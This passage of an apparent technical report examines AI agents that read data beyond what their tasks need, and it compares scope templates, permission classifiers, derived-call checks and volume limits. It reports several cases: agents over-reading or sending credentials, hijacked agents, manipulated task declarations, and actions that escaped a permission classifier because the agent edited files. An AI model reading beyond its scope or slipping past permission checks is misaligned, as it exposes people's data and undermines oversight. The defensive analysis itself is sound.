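Only asking the models for reasons made the results slightly worse, because they justified unnecessary calls. Most of the improvement came from telling them to remove calls. The full method lowered the privacy score by 43%, but the agents also missed more of the tools they needed.

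Vague requests again limit what SelfAudit can do. When a user asked "What's the latest on my social media?", one model planned five calls and removed only one, on the grounds that "latest" covered posts, messages and changes in followers. SelfAudit can reduce unneeded reading, but its prompt leaves the decision to the agent, so nothing stops the extra calls if the agent ignores the instruction or follows an attacker's instead.

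Agents may also choose tools with more privileges than a task needs, which *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines in simulated tasks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that 6 of 11 agents did this in more than 30% of 544 scenarios. This result concerns what the chosen tools could do, not how much the agents read with them.

### Longer office tasks

The agents in both benchmarks had short tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea that used 12 longer tasks, including preparing for new employees, handling a refund and booking a flight. The agents used MCP tools to work with files, databases, email and calendars, and the institutes deliberately left irrelevant data within reach. For instance, a code repository contained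 its history and other files in addition to those the task required.

Each institute built its own test system and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs. The institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, some for correctness and some for handling data safely. Another language model graded the runs, and people checked a sample of its decisions and agreed with at least 95% of those.

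Agents met every criterion in 15% to 58% of runs, depending on the model, the institute and the set of tasks, but they met 80% to 100% of individual safety criteria. Most failed runs therefore contained only a few mistakes.

Agents that did the job correctly did not always handle the data safely. In one task, a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent is not allowed to share. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met all the correctness criteria every time but never met all the safety criteria. The third met all the safety criteria every time but was correct slightly less often.

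Baek and colleagues set out to study risks that include excessive database queries and the retrieval of out-of-scope records, and they observed agents gathering more information than needed. But they do not separately report how often this happened, and most of their published criteria concern disclosure. In a meeting-scheduling task, for example, all three safety criteria are about who received the invitation, the notes or the internal information.

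One disagreement between the graders shows how a test of disclosure differs from a test of reading. An agent was asked to summarise all the issues in a code repository and remove secrets from them, but read only the titles. The grading model counted the run as safe because the agent had never seen the secrets. The human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had not shown that it could remove them. The reviewer's judgement was right for a test of redaction. In a test of reading, the agent's failure to open the issues would itself have been a result, though here it also meant that the agent had not done its job.

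The two institutes also got different results from the same models and tasks. On Singapore's six tasks, the best model met every criterion in 58% of runs at the Singapore institute and 35% at the Korean one. Such a rate measures a model together with its tools, instructions and surrounding software, so a company cannot assume a published figure will hold for its own agents.

### Data sent on

Two other studies measured the data that agents pass to outside services. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined chains of tools in which one tool retrieves data and a later one sends it somewhere. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a payment date and amount to an auditor. The agent reads the transaction record and also sends the credit card number and security code. The paper defines over-exposed data as data the agent sent that the user did not intend to share and the task did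 not require.

The researchers built 608 chains from a collection of real tools and tried each chain with five requests. In 57% of the chains, at least one request led to over-exposure. Over-exposure occurred in 38% of individual requests, and 65% of the data fields that agents sent in those requests were unnecessary. The 65% figure excludes requests without over-exposure, so it is not the share of unnecessary data across all requests.

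Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, studied the private information that agents put into their tool calls, much of which comes from the user's own request. Suppose someone asks about the weather near their oncologist's office. The weather service needs only the city, but the agent sends it the name and address of a cancer centre. In a test of three older models on 20 everyday tasks, 81% to 88% of tool calls contained private data that the tool did not need. With explicit privacy instructions, 36% to 76% did. Li and Xu also built software that shortens, generalises or removes such data before a call leaves the agent. It reduced their measure of exposure by 81% to 92%.

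Neither study shows how much agents read. An agent that reads 1,200 account records and sends the customer a one-line reply has sent almost nothing. Another agent may read only the one record it needs but send too much by forwarding all of it. A filter on outgoing data would limit what the recipient gets in both cases, but the first agent would still hold 1,199 other customers' records, which an attacker could later extract.

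### Evidence from workplaces

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is thinner. Two companies that sell access-management tools have surveyed likely buyers about the problem. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) covers a Delinea survey in which IT and security leaders reported or suspected that AI tools had accessed sensitive data beyond what a task required. Fewer than one in five organisations had noticed the latest instance as it happened. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) covers a 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. According to respondents, agents reached data outside their approval at about four in ten organisations.

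These answers are opinions, not measurements of what agents read. The vendors have an interest in the result, and many respondents could not have checked their answers. One administrator in the 1Password survey described the audit trails for non-human accounts as "basically nonexistent".

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes an incident in which an agent had valid permission. An engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to an access token in a configuration file, which also held production passwords and credentials for a human resources system and a business intelligence service. The assistant needed only the token, but it read the whole file in 10 separate sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. When it later worked in a copy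 of the project that lacked the file, it exposed more credentials by retrieving all of the computer's environment variables, which are program settings that often include passwords.

The account also has a commercial source, the security company NordLayer, whose monitoring product found the incident. It is still informative because the assistant did not break into anything. The number of distinct items was probably small, but they could give access to several unrelated systems. The repeated sessions show that an agent can read the same unneeded data many times before anyone notices.

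### Totals over long runs

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* that agents' plans often broke company policy even though every step passed its own check. None of the studies' main measures, however, would capture how much data an agent reads in total. In the billing example, they would miss that total if the support agent used one tool for each of the five data stores and its reply to the customer contained only the corrected bill.

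| Measure | Result for the support agent |
|---|---|
| PrivacyPeek: did the agent receive out-of-scope data? | Yes |
| OVERACT: tools called, divided by tools needed | 5 / 3, or about 1.7 |
| AgentRaft: unnecessary data sent on | None |
| Items read, divided by items needed | 1,260 / 15, or 84 |

The first result would be the same if the agent had opened one extra account record instead of 1,199. The second would not change either, because the ratio counts each tool once however often the agent calls it. Both measures show how common unneeded access is, as their designers intended, but not whether an agent typically reads one extra record or a thousand.

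The results of short runs are also not enough to work out the totals for long ones. If an agent picks up unneeded data in 20% of six-step tasks, the excess might keep growing over several hundred steps, or it might level off once the agent has found what it was looking for. A few runs might also account for nearly all of the excess. These possibilities call for different limits. The longest tasks in the Singapore and Korea evaluation took about 60 turns on average, but the institutes did not report how the amount of data grew during them. The institutes and Zhang, Han and colleagues all recorded every tool call, so researchers could count the distinct items in the existing logs.

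The benchmarks also leave out the tasks for which a limit on total data access would be most useful. Every case in PrivacyPeek has a minimum scope that the researchers could define in advance. Nobody can do that for an open-ended search, such as finding the customers affected by a billing fault, and none of these studies shows how many irrelevant records a careful agent would open during such a search. The results also provide little evidence about the newest systems. The most recent American models named in PrivacyPeek are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and OVERACT covers only Chinese models.

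## Turning a declared task into an expected scope

The researchers who measured excess reading wrote down in advance what the agent needed in each test case. A company whose agent handles hundreds of requests a day has to produce an expected scope for each one before the agent starts. People can write a template for each kind of task, or software can work out the scope from the task's wording. The company can revise the templates or the software's scopes using records of past runs.

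### Templates for each kind of task

The internet company Cloudflare has published a design based on templates. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock gives the example of a reconciliation task, which compares financial records. The template for this task lets the agent read three named tables and post to one channel. Someone writes it once and every later reconciliation uses it, so the number of templates depends on how many kinds of task there are, not on how often they run.

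When a task starts, the system calculates what Silverlock calls its capability ceiling:

1. It takes the template for this kind of task.
2. It removes anything that the person or system starting the task may not access.
3. It removes anything that the agent service may not access.
4. It applies the rules of the data's owners and of the organisation, which may remove more.
5. It denies every action that is not in what remains.

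Steps 2 and 3 take the intersection T ∩ P ∩ S, where T is what the template allows, P is what the person may access and S is what the agent service may access. An intersection can only remove permissions, so an overly broad template can't give an agent data that the person isn't allowed to see.

For the billing dispute, a template could allow the account record of the customer who opened the ticket, that customer's invoices for the past 12 months, and the billing pages of the policy manual. The customer number has to come from the ticketing system, because an agent that supplied the number itself could name any customer. If the manual has 30 billing pages, the scope covers 43 items, although this dispute needed only 15. The other 28 are policy pages, and letting the agent read them does little harm. The agent's 1,245 excess reads all fall outside the scope, so the system would have refused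 them.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), which examines several agents sharing the same systems, argues that real systems cannot scope permissions this finely. In its example, the coordinator role covers a whole queue of incidents, but the rota assigns the agent in that role only one. Many existing roles are this broad, but software placed in front of the queue can still check the incident number in each call. The objection is stronger when a tool accepts any database query the agent writes, because the software then has to work out which records the query will return.

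### Permissions predicted from the wording

Templates depend on someone anticipating each kind of task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested software that reads the task description instead. The test used 600 descriptions of work in six departments of an invented company. Each description came with the smallest set of permissions the task required, chosen from a list of 15 that included reading a database and sending email outside the company.

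The system grants a permission only if the department's role includes it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with the task's other permissions. The classifier is a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the descriptions and tested on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six worked examples, and with a simple method based on word frequencies.

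| Classifier | Tasks granted an unneeded permission | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| Trained model | 23% | 21% |

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, should be at least 90%. No setting met both. The trained model's most cautious setting reached 94% precision, but 27% of tasks lacked a needed permission.

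The comparison with roles was much more favorable. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so granting all 15 scored 31 points. Department roles alone removed 27.9% of those points, while roles and the classifier together removed 84.4%. This is good evidence that a task usually needs far less than its role allows. But the measure also counts the removal of permissions the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With roles and the classifier together, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed.

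Stricter or looser settings may not solve this. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* had models decide which files an agent could read, change or run in 120 tasks. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), leading models in that study omitted necessary permissions and also granted unused or sensitive ones.

Coarse permissions are another difficulty. A single permission, "database_read", accounted for a quarter of the trained model's unneeded grants. Noyan suggests splitting it by the sensitivity of the data. In the billing example, even if the classifier correctly grants access to the customer database and the policy manual and withholds the chat and contract systems, setting a limit on total access would still require knowing whose records the task concerns.

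| Data store | Items the agent read | Allowed by the template | Allowed by the predicted permissions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Account records | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Invoices | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Policy pages | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chat transcripts | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Contracts | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,260** | **15** | **1,214** |

The classifier's output is correct here, but enforcing it would stop only 46 of the 1,245 excess reads. It reduces the number of systems the agent can use without limiting the number of customers whose data the agent can read.

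### Predicting what the user would allow

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a user's decisions about personal data. They showed 205 people in the US tasks for an imaginary assistant, such as booking a flight. For each piece of data the assistant requested, participants chose whether to always share it, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task did not need.

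The prediction software combined a language model, which saw some of the person's earlier answers, with a method that finds people who answered similarly. It predicted 85.1% of "always" and "never" decisions correctly. About 69% of those decisions were "always", so approving every request would have been about 69% accurate. The prediction software approved 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of requests, so people would have to decide the rest.

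These predictions are also a poor guide to what a task needs. About 97% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once, and when people wrongly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. Software that learned their habits perfectly would repeat these mistakes. Its predictions are more useful as an additional limit, since a user may reasonably withhold data even when a task needs it.

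### Deriving the exact calls

A more precise method is to derive the individual calls a task requires. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, built a system called PAuth that does this in five steps:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so that the agent cannot change it, and every server involved receives a copy.
2. A language model on each server translates the text into a short program.
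3. Ordinary software extracts the calls that this server should expect, with a formula for every value in them.
4. When the agent makes a call, the server checks it against those formulas. Values from other servers carry signatures, so the agent cannot invent them.
5. If the call does not match, the server asks the user.

For example, suppose a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account. If Citi reports a balance of $1,200, Chase accepts a $300 payment to Citi but asks the user about a $301 payment or a payment to anyone else.

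Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that fell outside them, and it caught all 634. It also let all 100 tasks run without interruption when their descriptions specified everything. With the original wording, it did so for only 71, because the other 29 descriptions left out details or referred to information stored elsewhere. The researchers wrote the fuller descriptions themselves, so the result shows how PAuth handles precise requests but not how often users make them. Translating a task cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents on average, depending on the model and the type of task. Each server has to do its own translation and receives the whole task, including parts that concern other companies.

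The task "Settle the billing dispute on this account" would be hard for PAuth because it specifies a goal but not the steps. A server could infer that the agent needs the account record, but not which invoices and policy pages matter. If the request named the account, its last 12 invoices and the two policy pages, PAuth could derive a scope of exactly 15 items. But someone would first have to work out which pages were relevant, which is part of the agent's job.

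PAuth also checks the call, not the size of the reply. If the company's only account tool returned every customer's record at once, one permitted call would give the agent all 10,000.

### Revising the scope from past runs

A first template will probably be wrong somewhere. Cloudflare's design includes a Grant Review Loop, which compares each template with what happened when agents used it. If agents never used a permission in many successful runs, the loop proposes removing it. If the system keeps refusing the same access and the work fails, the loop may propose adding it, provided the task's definition and the data's owner support the change. A person decides whether to accept each proposal, and the new template applies only to later tasks.

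In the billing example, the records might show that the agent failed to settle 30 of 200 disputes after the system refused it the customer's chat transcripts. If those customers all said that staff had promised them a refund in a chat, the company would have a good reason to add transcripts to the template, limited to those of the customer with the dispute.

Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine in the records, and that a permission agents almost never use may be essential for recovering from a rare failure. The records also show what agents used, which may be more than they needed. A review that treated every permission in use as necessary would include the excess in the template.

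An experiment can help distinguish the access an agent needs from the access it merely uses. *Aletheia* (2026) tests the permissions requested for coding agents in a software project's instructions. It removes a permission and reruns the task. If the agent still succeeds, the permission was probably unnecessary. A company could test its templates in a similar way, but it would have to repeat the runs because agents don't always take the same steps.

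### Vague requests

Vague wording causes trouble for every method that relies on the task description. PAuth interrupts the user, while Sapien, a Google system that also derives rules from the request, can be too permissive. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that a request such as "handle my inbox" produces a broad policy that may allow harmful calls. Such a system would therefore be most permissive on vague requests, where agents also tend to make more unneeded calls.

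A template avoids some of this because its contents don't depend on how the user phrases the request. But someone or something still has to choose the template. "My bill has looked wrong since I moved" could be a billing dispute or a request to correct an address. Asking the customer is safer than combining both templates. An agent given an unclear request may guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents with underspecified instructions and found that between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

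### Work whose needs appear on the way

Sometimes a request is clear but nobody can list in advance the data the task will need. Sapien handles one version of this problem by writing its rules in stages. If a user says "Do the tasks on my TODO list", the initial policy allows the agent only to fetch the list. A language model then reads the list and writes rules for the tasks on it. This works because the user has said where the remaining instructions are.

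A search for customers affected by a billing fault has no such list. Tiffany and colleagues report that Sapien often leaves read-only tools unrestricted to avoid blocking legitimate exploration. Agents using Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted agents, and its policies ruled out 93–95% of simulated attacks in short tasks and 62–85% in longer ones. These tests measured whether an agent already under an attacker's control could achieve a particular goal, such as altering a file. They did not measure how much data the agent could read.

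Scientific work raises the same difficulty. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a paper on agents in high-performance computing, lists as an open question how users should specify the scope of a task when the research is exploratory.

For such tasks, the scope can specify kinds and amounts of data instead of particular items. The company might let the agent open at most 200 account records of customers on the affected tariff, in any order. The agent could follow up on what it finds, but the limit would stop it from reading all 10,000 accounts. The company would have to accept that some of the 200 records would be irrelevant.

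### Tasks that need broad access

Some tasks legitimately require an agent to read a very large number of records. If the company moves its 10,000 accounts to a new billing system, the expected scope includes every account record, and an agent that stopped after 1,260 would have read too few. A limit suitable for billing disputes would interfere with the migration.

The scope can still be narrow in other respects. A migration needs every account but not the chat transcripts. An ordinary program can also do the copying and give the agent only counts and error messages, so the agent reads few records or none. An agent that builds a search index needs the text of every document it covers, but the company can exclude whole systems, such as personnel files. In an audit, a sample is often enough, but the auditor should choose it, because a department that could set the limits of its own audit could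 hide records.

Exact derivation works poorly for these jobs. PAuth writes loops out as a fixed series of steps, so moving 10,000 accounts one at a time would take thousands of steps. A tool that moved the whole batch in one call would avoid the long series, but PAuth would then check only that one call.

Broad tasks also make excess access less useful as a warning sign. An attacker who takes over the migration agent can read every account record without leaving the expected scope. Noyan notes that an attacker can wait for a task started by a highly privileged user. An attacker could also wait for a broad task. It makes sense to give these jobs their own templates, restrict who can start them and set an end time, so that an agent cannot get the same access by describing a billing dispute as a migration.

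### Who controls the declaration

An expected scope offers little protection if an attacker can influence the text it comes from. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much if someone tampered with the task description, but tested only legitimate descriptions. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about PAuth, because a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended.

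Customer support is especially exposed because the task often begins with a message from a stranger. A customer could write, "Please compare my bill with those of everyone on my tariff." If software derives the scope from that message, the customer helps decide which other people's records the agent may open. With a template, the message can at most affect which kind of task the system chooses, and the customer number comes from the login.

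Other designs restrict what the rule-writing software can see. Sapien initially shows it only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) also lets it use information that the developers have marked as trusted. More context can make the rules more accurate, but it gives an attacker more places to interfere. Sapien's staged rules have the same trade-off, since anyone who can edit the user's TODO list can change what the agent is allowed to do.

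PAuth has a related weakness. To avoid interruptions, the agent may look up missing details and propose a more specific version of the task for the user to sign. A compromised agent could insert the wrong account number. PAuth highlights the inserted details, but its protection then depends on the user reading them carefully.

### Widening a scope during a task

Even a good scope will sometimes omit something the agent needs. Under Cloudflare's design, the scope can shrink during a task, but nobody may widen it, and any further access requires a new task in a separate environment. An attacker who controls the agent therefore can't talk anyone into extending its access. However, the restriction can interrupt legitimate work. An agent that discovers late in a dispute that it needs a chat transcript has to stop, and someone must authorise a second task. This may tempt people to write broader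 templates, since, as Silverlock notes, policy owners may grant too much to avoid support requests.

Letting the user approve extra access keeps the work going, but users may approve almost anything. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but participants in Wu and colleagues' study often shared data that a request did not need. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) proposes offering users a choice of limited permissions instead of a general "Allow" button. In a billing dispute, the user could then release one customer's transcripts from March without opening the whole chat system.

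The owner of the data can also approve extensions before the task starts. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that can request access to an additional file only if the task's rules already list it as available on demand. The agent loses this access when it finishes the step that required it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes deducting each extension from a budget, with larger deductions for more powerful access and for repeated requests. This proposal is still untested. Both approaches avoid interrupting the user, but the owner has to foresee what the agent might need, and a hijacked agent can request everything on the list.

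Finally, a language model can decide on each request. This is quick, and nobody has to predict the requests in advance, but the model can be wrong. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a test of Claude Code's permission system on deliberately ambiguous cases, where the system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. In the same test, 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the system's classifier, because the agent carried them out by editing files.

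## Measuring volume and breadth, and choosing a limit

An expected scope can specify an amount instead of specific items, as in the limit of 200 account records for the billing-fault search. To set such a limit, a company has to decide what to count and how much to allow. The unit matters as much as the number, because a total that looks small in one unit can be very large in another.

### What each unit leaves out

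| What the agent reads | Calls | Rows returned | Distinct records | Data stores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 10,000 account records, in one query | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| One account record, 500 times | 500 | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| The average balance of all 10,000 accounts | 1 | 1 | 10,000 used, none returned | 1 |
| A patient's whole record, when two fields were enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One file from each of 30 departments | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

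Calls are the easiest unit to count, but one call can return a single value, a whole table, or no records at all. *Sophrosyne* (2026), which tested agents that write database queries, counted the calls in which an agent looked up a table's structure. Agents made up to 65% more of these calls than the tables in the correct query required. This count is a useful measure of wasted effort, but an agent could make all of those calls without reading any customer's data.

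Counting returned rows measures data access more closely, but a summary can draw on far more rows than it returns. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a gateway that counts the values returned, the conditions tested and the source data behind each answer. One test query combined orders with their line items and returned three rows, which drew on 1,200,000 facts (individual rows and values in the source tables).

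Whether such a summary should count as large or small depends on what the policy protects. The average balance of 10,000 customers reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but the company may want to hide it from a competitor. Averages over small groups are riskier for individuals. Someone who knows the average salary of ten employees, and the average for the same group without its manager, can calculate the manager's salary.

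The number of bytes depends partly on how a system stores and sends its data. A scanned letter can take up more space than 10,000 customer names, while a company's most important passwords may fit on one page of text.

Calls, rows and bytes also increase when an agent repeats itself. Wu ran a scripted series of 100 queries, many of them repeats or rewordings of earlier ones, under separate limits on queries, rows and distinct facts. Each limit was 70% of what the whole series would use. Under the limits on queries and rows, the series still retrieved all 18 of its source facts, presumably because so many queries added nothing new. Under the limit on distinct facts, it retrieved 12.

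A count of distinct records isn't inflated by repeated reads, but it doesn't measure how much of each record the agent reads. In the hospital case that Zhang, Han and colleagues describe, a request for the whole record and a request for the two blood-sugar results each return one row about one person, so only a count of fields distinguishes them.

Counting people is harder, because the system has to link each record to the people it concerns. An account record carries a customer number, but an email thread may mention 20 people without identifying any of them in a form that software can reliably match. Data stores are easy to count, but the count depends on how a company organises its data. If the company merges its invoices and contracts into one database, an agent that reads both will use one store instead of two, even though it reads the same documents.

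### Formulas for volume and breadth

Let A be the set of distinct items an agent has read, and let E be the expected scope, here the 15 items needed for the billing dispute. As before, bars denote the number of items in a set, and A \ E is the set of items in A that are not in E.

- Excess is |A \ E|, which is 1,245 for the support agent.
- The ratio is |A| / |E|, or 1,260 / 15 = 84.
- Coverage is |P(A)| / N, where P(A) is the set of people whose records the agent has read and N is the size of the population. For the support agent, this is 1,200 / 10,000, or 12%.
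- The number of stores is |S(A)|, where S(A) is the set of data stores the items came from. The agent used 5, and the expected scope covers 3.
- Spread is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the items that came from store i. This quantity is called entropy. The number 2^H is easier to interpret, because it gives the number of equally used stores that would produce the same spread. An agent that reads equally from four stores has H = 2 and 2^H = 4.

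The ratio can mislead when the scope is very small or very large. Zhang, Wan and colleagues point out that one unneeded tool call doubles the ratio if the task needed one call, but raises it only to 1.33 if the task needed three. An agent that needs 10,000 records and reads those plus another 2,000 has a ratio of only 1.2, but its excess is larger than the support agent's. The ratio also stays at 1 when an agent reads wrong records in place of the same number of needed ones, while the excess includes those wrong reads.

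Coverage depends on which population it is measured against. *AgBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal devices, reports the share of sensitive items in a task's input files that reached an AI model in the cloud. Its researchers identified those items by hand. For the support agent, the population could be all customers or only those in one town, and the same access could be 12% of all customers but 100% of those in the town.

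Al Khalil and colleagues faced this problem in the land register, where no reader is allowed to learn all the owners in a region. With fixed districts, a reader could stay under the limit in two neighbouring districts and still learn every owner along their shared border. The researchers therefore define overlapping zones, each made up of a parcel and its immediate neighbours.

A second invented agent shows why volume and breadth need separate measures. An office assistant's declared task is to find the current travel expense form. It needs two files from the finance department, the form and its instructions. Each department keeps its files in its own store. The agent opens the two files it needs, but also opens one file in each of 29 other departments, including personnel and legal.

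| Measure | Support agent | Office assistant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Items read | 1,260 | 31 |
| Excess | 1,245 | 29 |
| Ratio | 84 | 15.5 |
| Share of customers covered | 12% | 0% |
| Stores used (needed) | 5 (3) | 30 (1) |
| Equally used stores, 2^H (in expected scope) | 1.3 (1.9) | 29.6 (1.0) |

A limit of 100 excess items would stop the support agent early and never affect the office assistant, while a limit of ten data stores would do the reverse.

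The spread across stores is a poor warning sign for the support agent, because 95% of the items it read were account records, which made the spread lower than in the expected scope. The same formula works much better if pᵢ is the share of items about customer i. By that measure, the agent's account records and invoices were spread as widely as if it had read equally from about 1,179 customers, when the task concerned one. Even then, a single stray read barely changes the entropy, even if the file is the most sensitive in the company. A plain count of people or stores is easier to explain and harder to misread.

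### Weighting items by sensitivity

The measures above treat all items alike, so a thousand public web pages count for a thousand times as much as one medical file. This can hide large differences in how much personal data agents access. In OVERACT, agents had nearly the same average ratio in online shopping (1.47) as in healthcare (1.53), but their unneeded calls in healthcare returned almost four times as many kinds of personal data. The privacy score behind that comparison also treats every kind of personal data equally, as Zhang, Wan and colleagues acknowledge, so the currency of a bank account counts as much as the last four digits of a social security number.

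Harel, Shabtai and colleagues (2012), in *M-Score*, proposed a measure that combines sensitivity with quantity. They were concerned with insiders who have legitimate access to an organisation's data, and wanted to estimate how much harm someone could do with the data they had seen. Eng (2020), in *tkl-Score*, explains the calculation:

1. Experts give each sensitive value, such as a diagnosis, a weight between 0 and 1.
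2. For each record, the weights are added up, and any sum above 1 is reduced to 1.
3. This sum is divided by the number of people the record could describe. If two people in the full table share the same job, city and gender, a record that shows only those details could belong to either, so its score is halved.
4. The highest score of any record is multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of records.

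In symbols:

M = n^(1/x) × max over r of [ min(1, Σᵢ wᵣᵢ) / Dᵣ ]

Here n is the number of records, wᵣᵢ is the weight of sensitive value i in record r, and Dᵣ is the number of records in the full table with the same identifying details. The parameter x, which is at least 1, determines how much the number of records affects the score. If x is 1, the score is proportional to n, and as x grows, the score approaches that of the most sensitive record alone.

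Eng gives an example with four patients. The most sensitive record belongs to a man with HIV, and its weights add to 2.5, which the cap reduces to 1. One other man in the full table has the same job and city, which halves the record's score to 0.5. The M-score of the four records is 4 × 0.5 = 2 if x is 1, about 0.57 if x is 10, and 0.5 if x is extremely large.

Applied to agents, the formula gives a thousand public pages a score of 0, since all their weights are 0, while one identifiable medical file can score 1. Suppose each customer account record names its owner and has a total weight of 0.2. The support agent's 1,200 account records score 240 if x is 1, but less than the medical file if x is above about 4.4. Choosing x therefore means deciding how many mildly sensitive records are as bad as one very sensitive record, and Eng notes that any value between the extremes is arbitrary.

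The M-score also exaggerates some totals, because it treats every record as if it were as sensitive as the worst one. In another of Eng's examples, nine records score 0.0001 each and a tenth scores 1. Their M-score with x = 1 is 10, although the individual scores add up to only 1.0009. If an agent reads the nine minor records first and the tenth later, the M-scores of the two reads also add up to 1.0009. A system that uses the M-score therefore has to recalculate it for everything the agent has read so far, or an agent could lower its total by splitting one read into several.

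A later measure, L-Severity, adds up the record scores instead of multiplying the highest one. This avoids the exaggeration, but as Eng describes it, a record's score has no upper limit, so it is hard to say what counts as high. Both measures can also understate a risk. If two women in the table share a job, a city and a diagnosis, anyone who knows that a particular woman is one of them learns her diagnosis, yet both measures halve the score because either record could be hers. Eng's own measure, which *The tkl-Score for Data-Sharing Misuseability* also presents, increases the score in such cases.

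Setting the weights takes work because the original method has experts compare sensitive values in pairs, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of values. Many agents also read text, which has no columns to weight. Vartanian and Shabtai, in *TM-Score*, extended the idea to text because insiders gradually see more and more sensitive material that they are authorised to read. *Dynamic sensitivity-based access control* (2011) uses the M-score to assign an access class to each set of records, so the permission a reader needs depends on the whole set. For many companies, it may be good enough to replace the weights with three or four sensitivity levels, each with its own limit, such as 200 ordinary records but only 5 medical ones.

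### Basing a limit on the task, past runs or harm

A company can work out a limit from the task. For a review of named records, Wu multiplies the number of permitted rows by the number of fields in each. For a report on averages, the limit has to allow enough source data for the average that uses the most, which may be an entire table. In that case, the limit no longer restricts what the agent reads within that table, although it can still keep the agent out of others.

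Setting a limit for a search requires an estimate of how many records it will need. If earlier billing faults affected about 40 customers, and one in four of the records that staff opened was relevant, a new search should need about 160 records. A limit of 200 leaves some room for error. Wu adds a sensible test for any limit: if an agent may open 1,000 records, the outcome has to be acceptable even if it opens all 1,000.

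The second approach relies on past runs. The company sorts the totals from earlier runs of the same kind of task and picks a quantile, such as the 99th percentile, which is the smallest total that at least 99% of the runs did not exceed. If future work resembles past work, a limit at that level will refuse about 1% of legitimate runs. This requires no theory of what the task needs, but it has three weaknesses:

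- As with templates revised from past runs, earlier excess carries over. If agents habitually read twice as much as necessary, the limit will be twice as high as it should be.
- High percentiles require many runs. Even if a company sets its limit at the highest total among 50 comparable runs, the next run has about a 2% chance of exceeding it.
- Different kinds of task need separate limits. If a company mixed billing disputes with account migrations, the migrations would push the limit far above anything a dispute could need.

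The third approach bases the limit on the harm. In some cases the harm comes from completing a set, so the limit can be close to the size of the set. Al Khalil and colleagues take the number of parcels in a zone and subtract a margin to allow for the zone's growth and for what readers already know. If a zone of 12 parcels is not expected to grow and an average reader already knows two of the owners, a single reader could look up 12 − 1 − 2 = 9. The 1 is subtracted so that the reader never gets the complete list.

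In other cases the harm comes from what someone could estimate from the records. The cap of 20 account records discussed earlier kept estimates of the company's discount rate uncertain by about 22 percentage points, and a company that could tolerate a more accurate estimate could allow more records. But if each record exposes another customer, the harm starts with the first record and grows with each one, so the company has to decide how large a loss it would accept from one compromised run.

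These approaches can give different limits, and the lowest is not always the best. If an agent needs 160 records but the harm becomes unacceptable at 50, a limit of 50 will make the task fail. The company could instead split the work, remove sensitive fields from the records or have a person do part of the search.

### Refused work against tolerated excess

Raising a limit lets more legitimate runs finish but also lets a careless or hijacked agent read more. Suppose a company has checked the logs of 1,000 billing disputes and found no unneeded reads in them. The agent read at most 20 items in 700 of the disputes, 21 to 50 in 200, 51 to 100 in 70, 101 to 200 in 20, 201 to 500 in 9, and more than 500 in one.

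To compare limits, the company assumes that each refusal of a legitimate run costs $10 in staff time. It also expects an attacker to take over one run for every 1,000 legitimate ones. The hijacked agent reads the 15 items its dispute needs, then reads other customers' data until it reaches the limit. Each item of other customers' data it reads costs the company $5.

| Limit on items | Legitimate runs refused | Excess in the hijacked run | Total cost |
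|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 300 | 5 | $3,025 |
| 50 | 100 | 35 | $1,175 |
| 100 | 30 | 85 | $725 |
| 200 | 10 | 185 | $1,025 |
| 500 | 1 | 485 | $2,435 |

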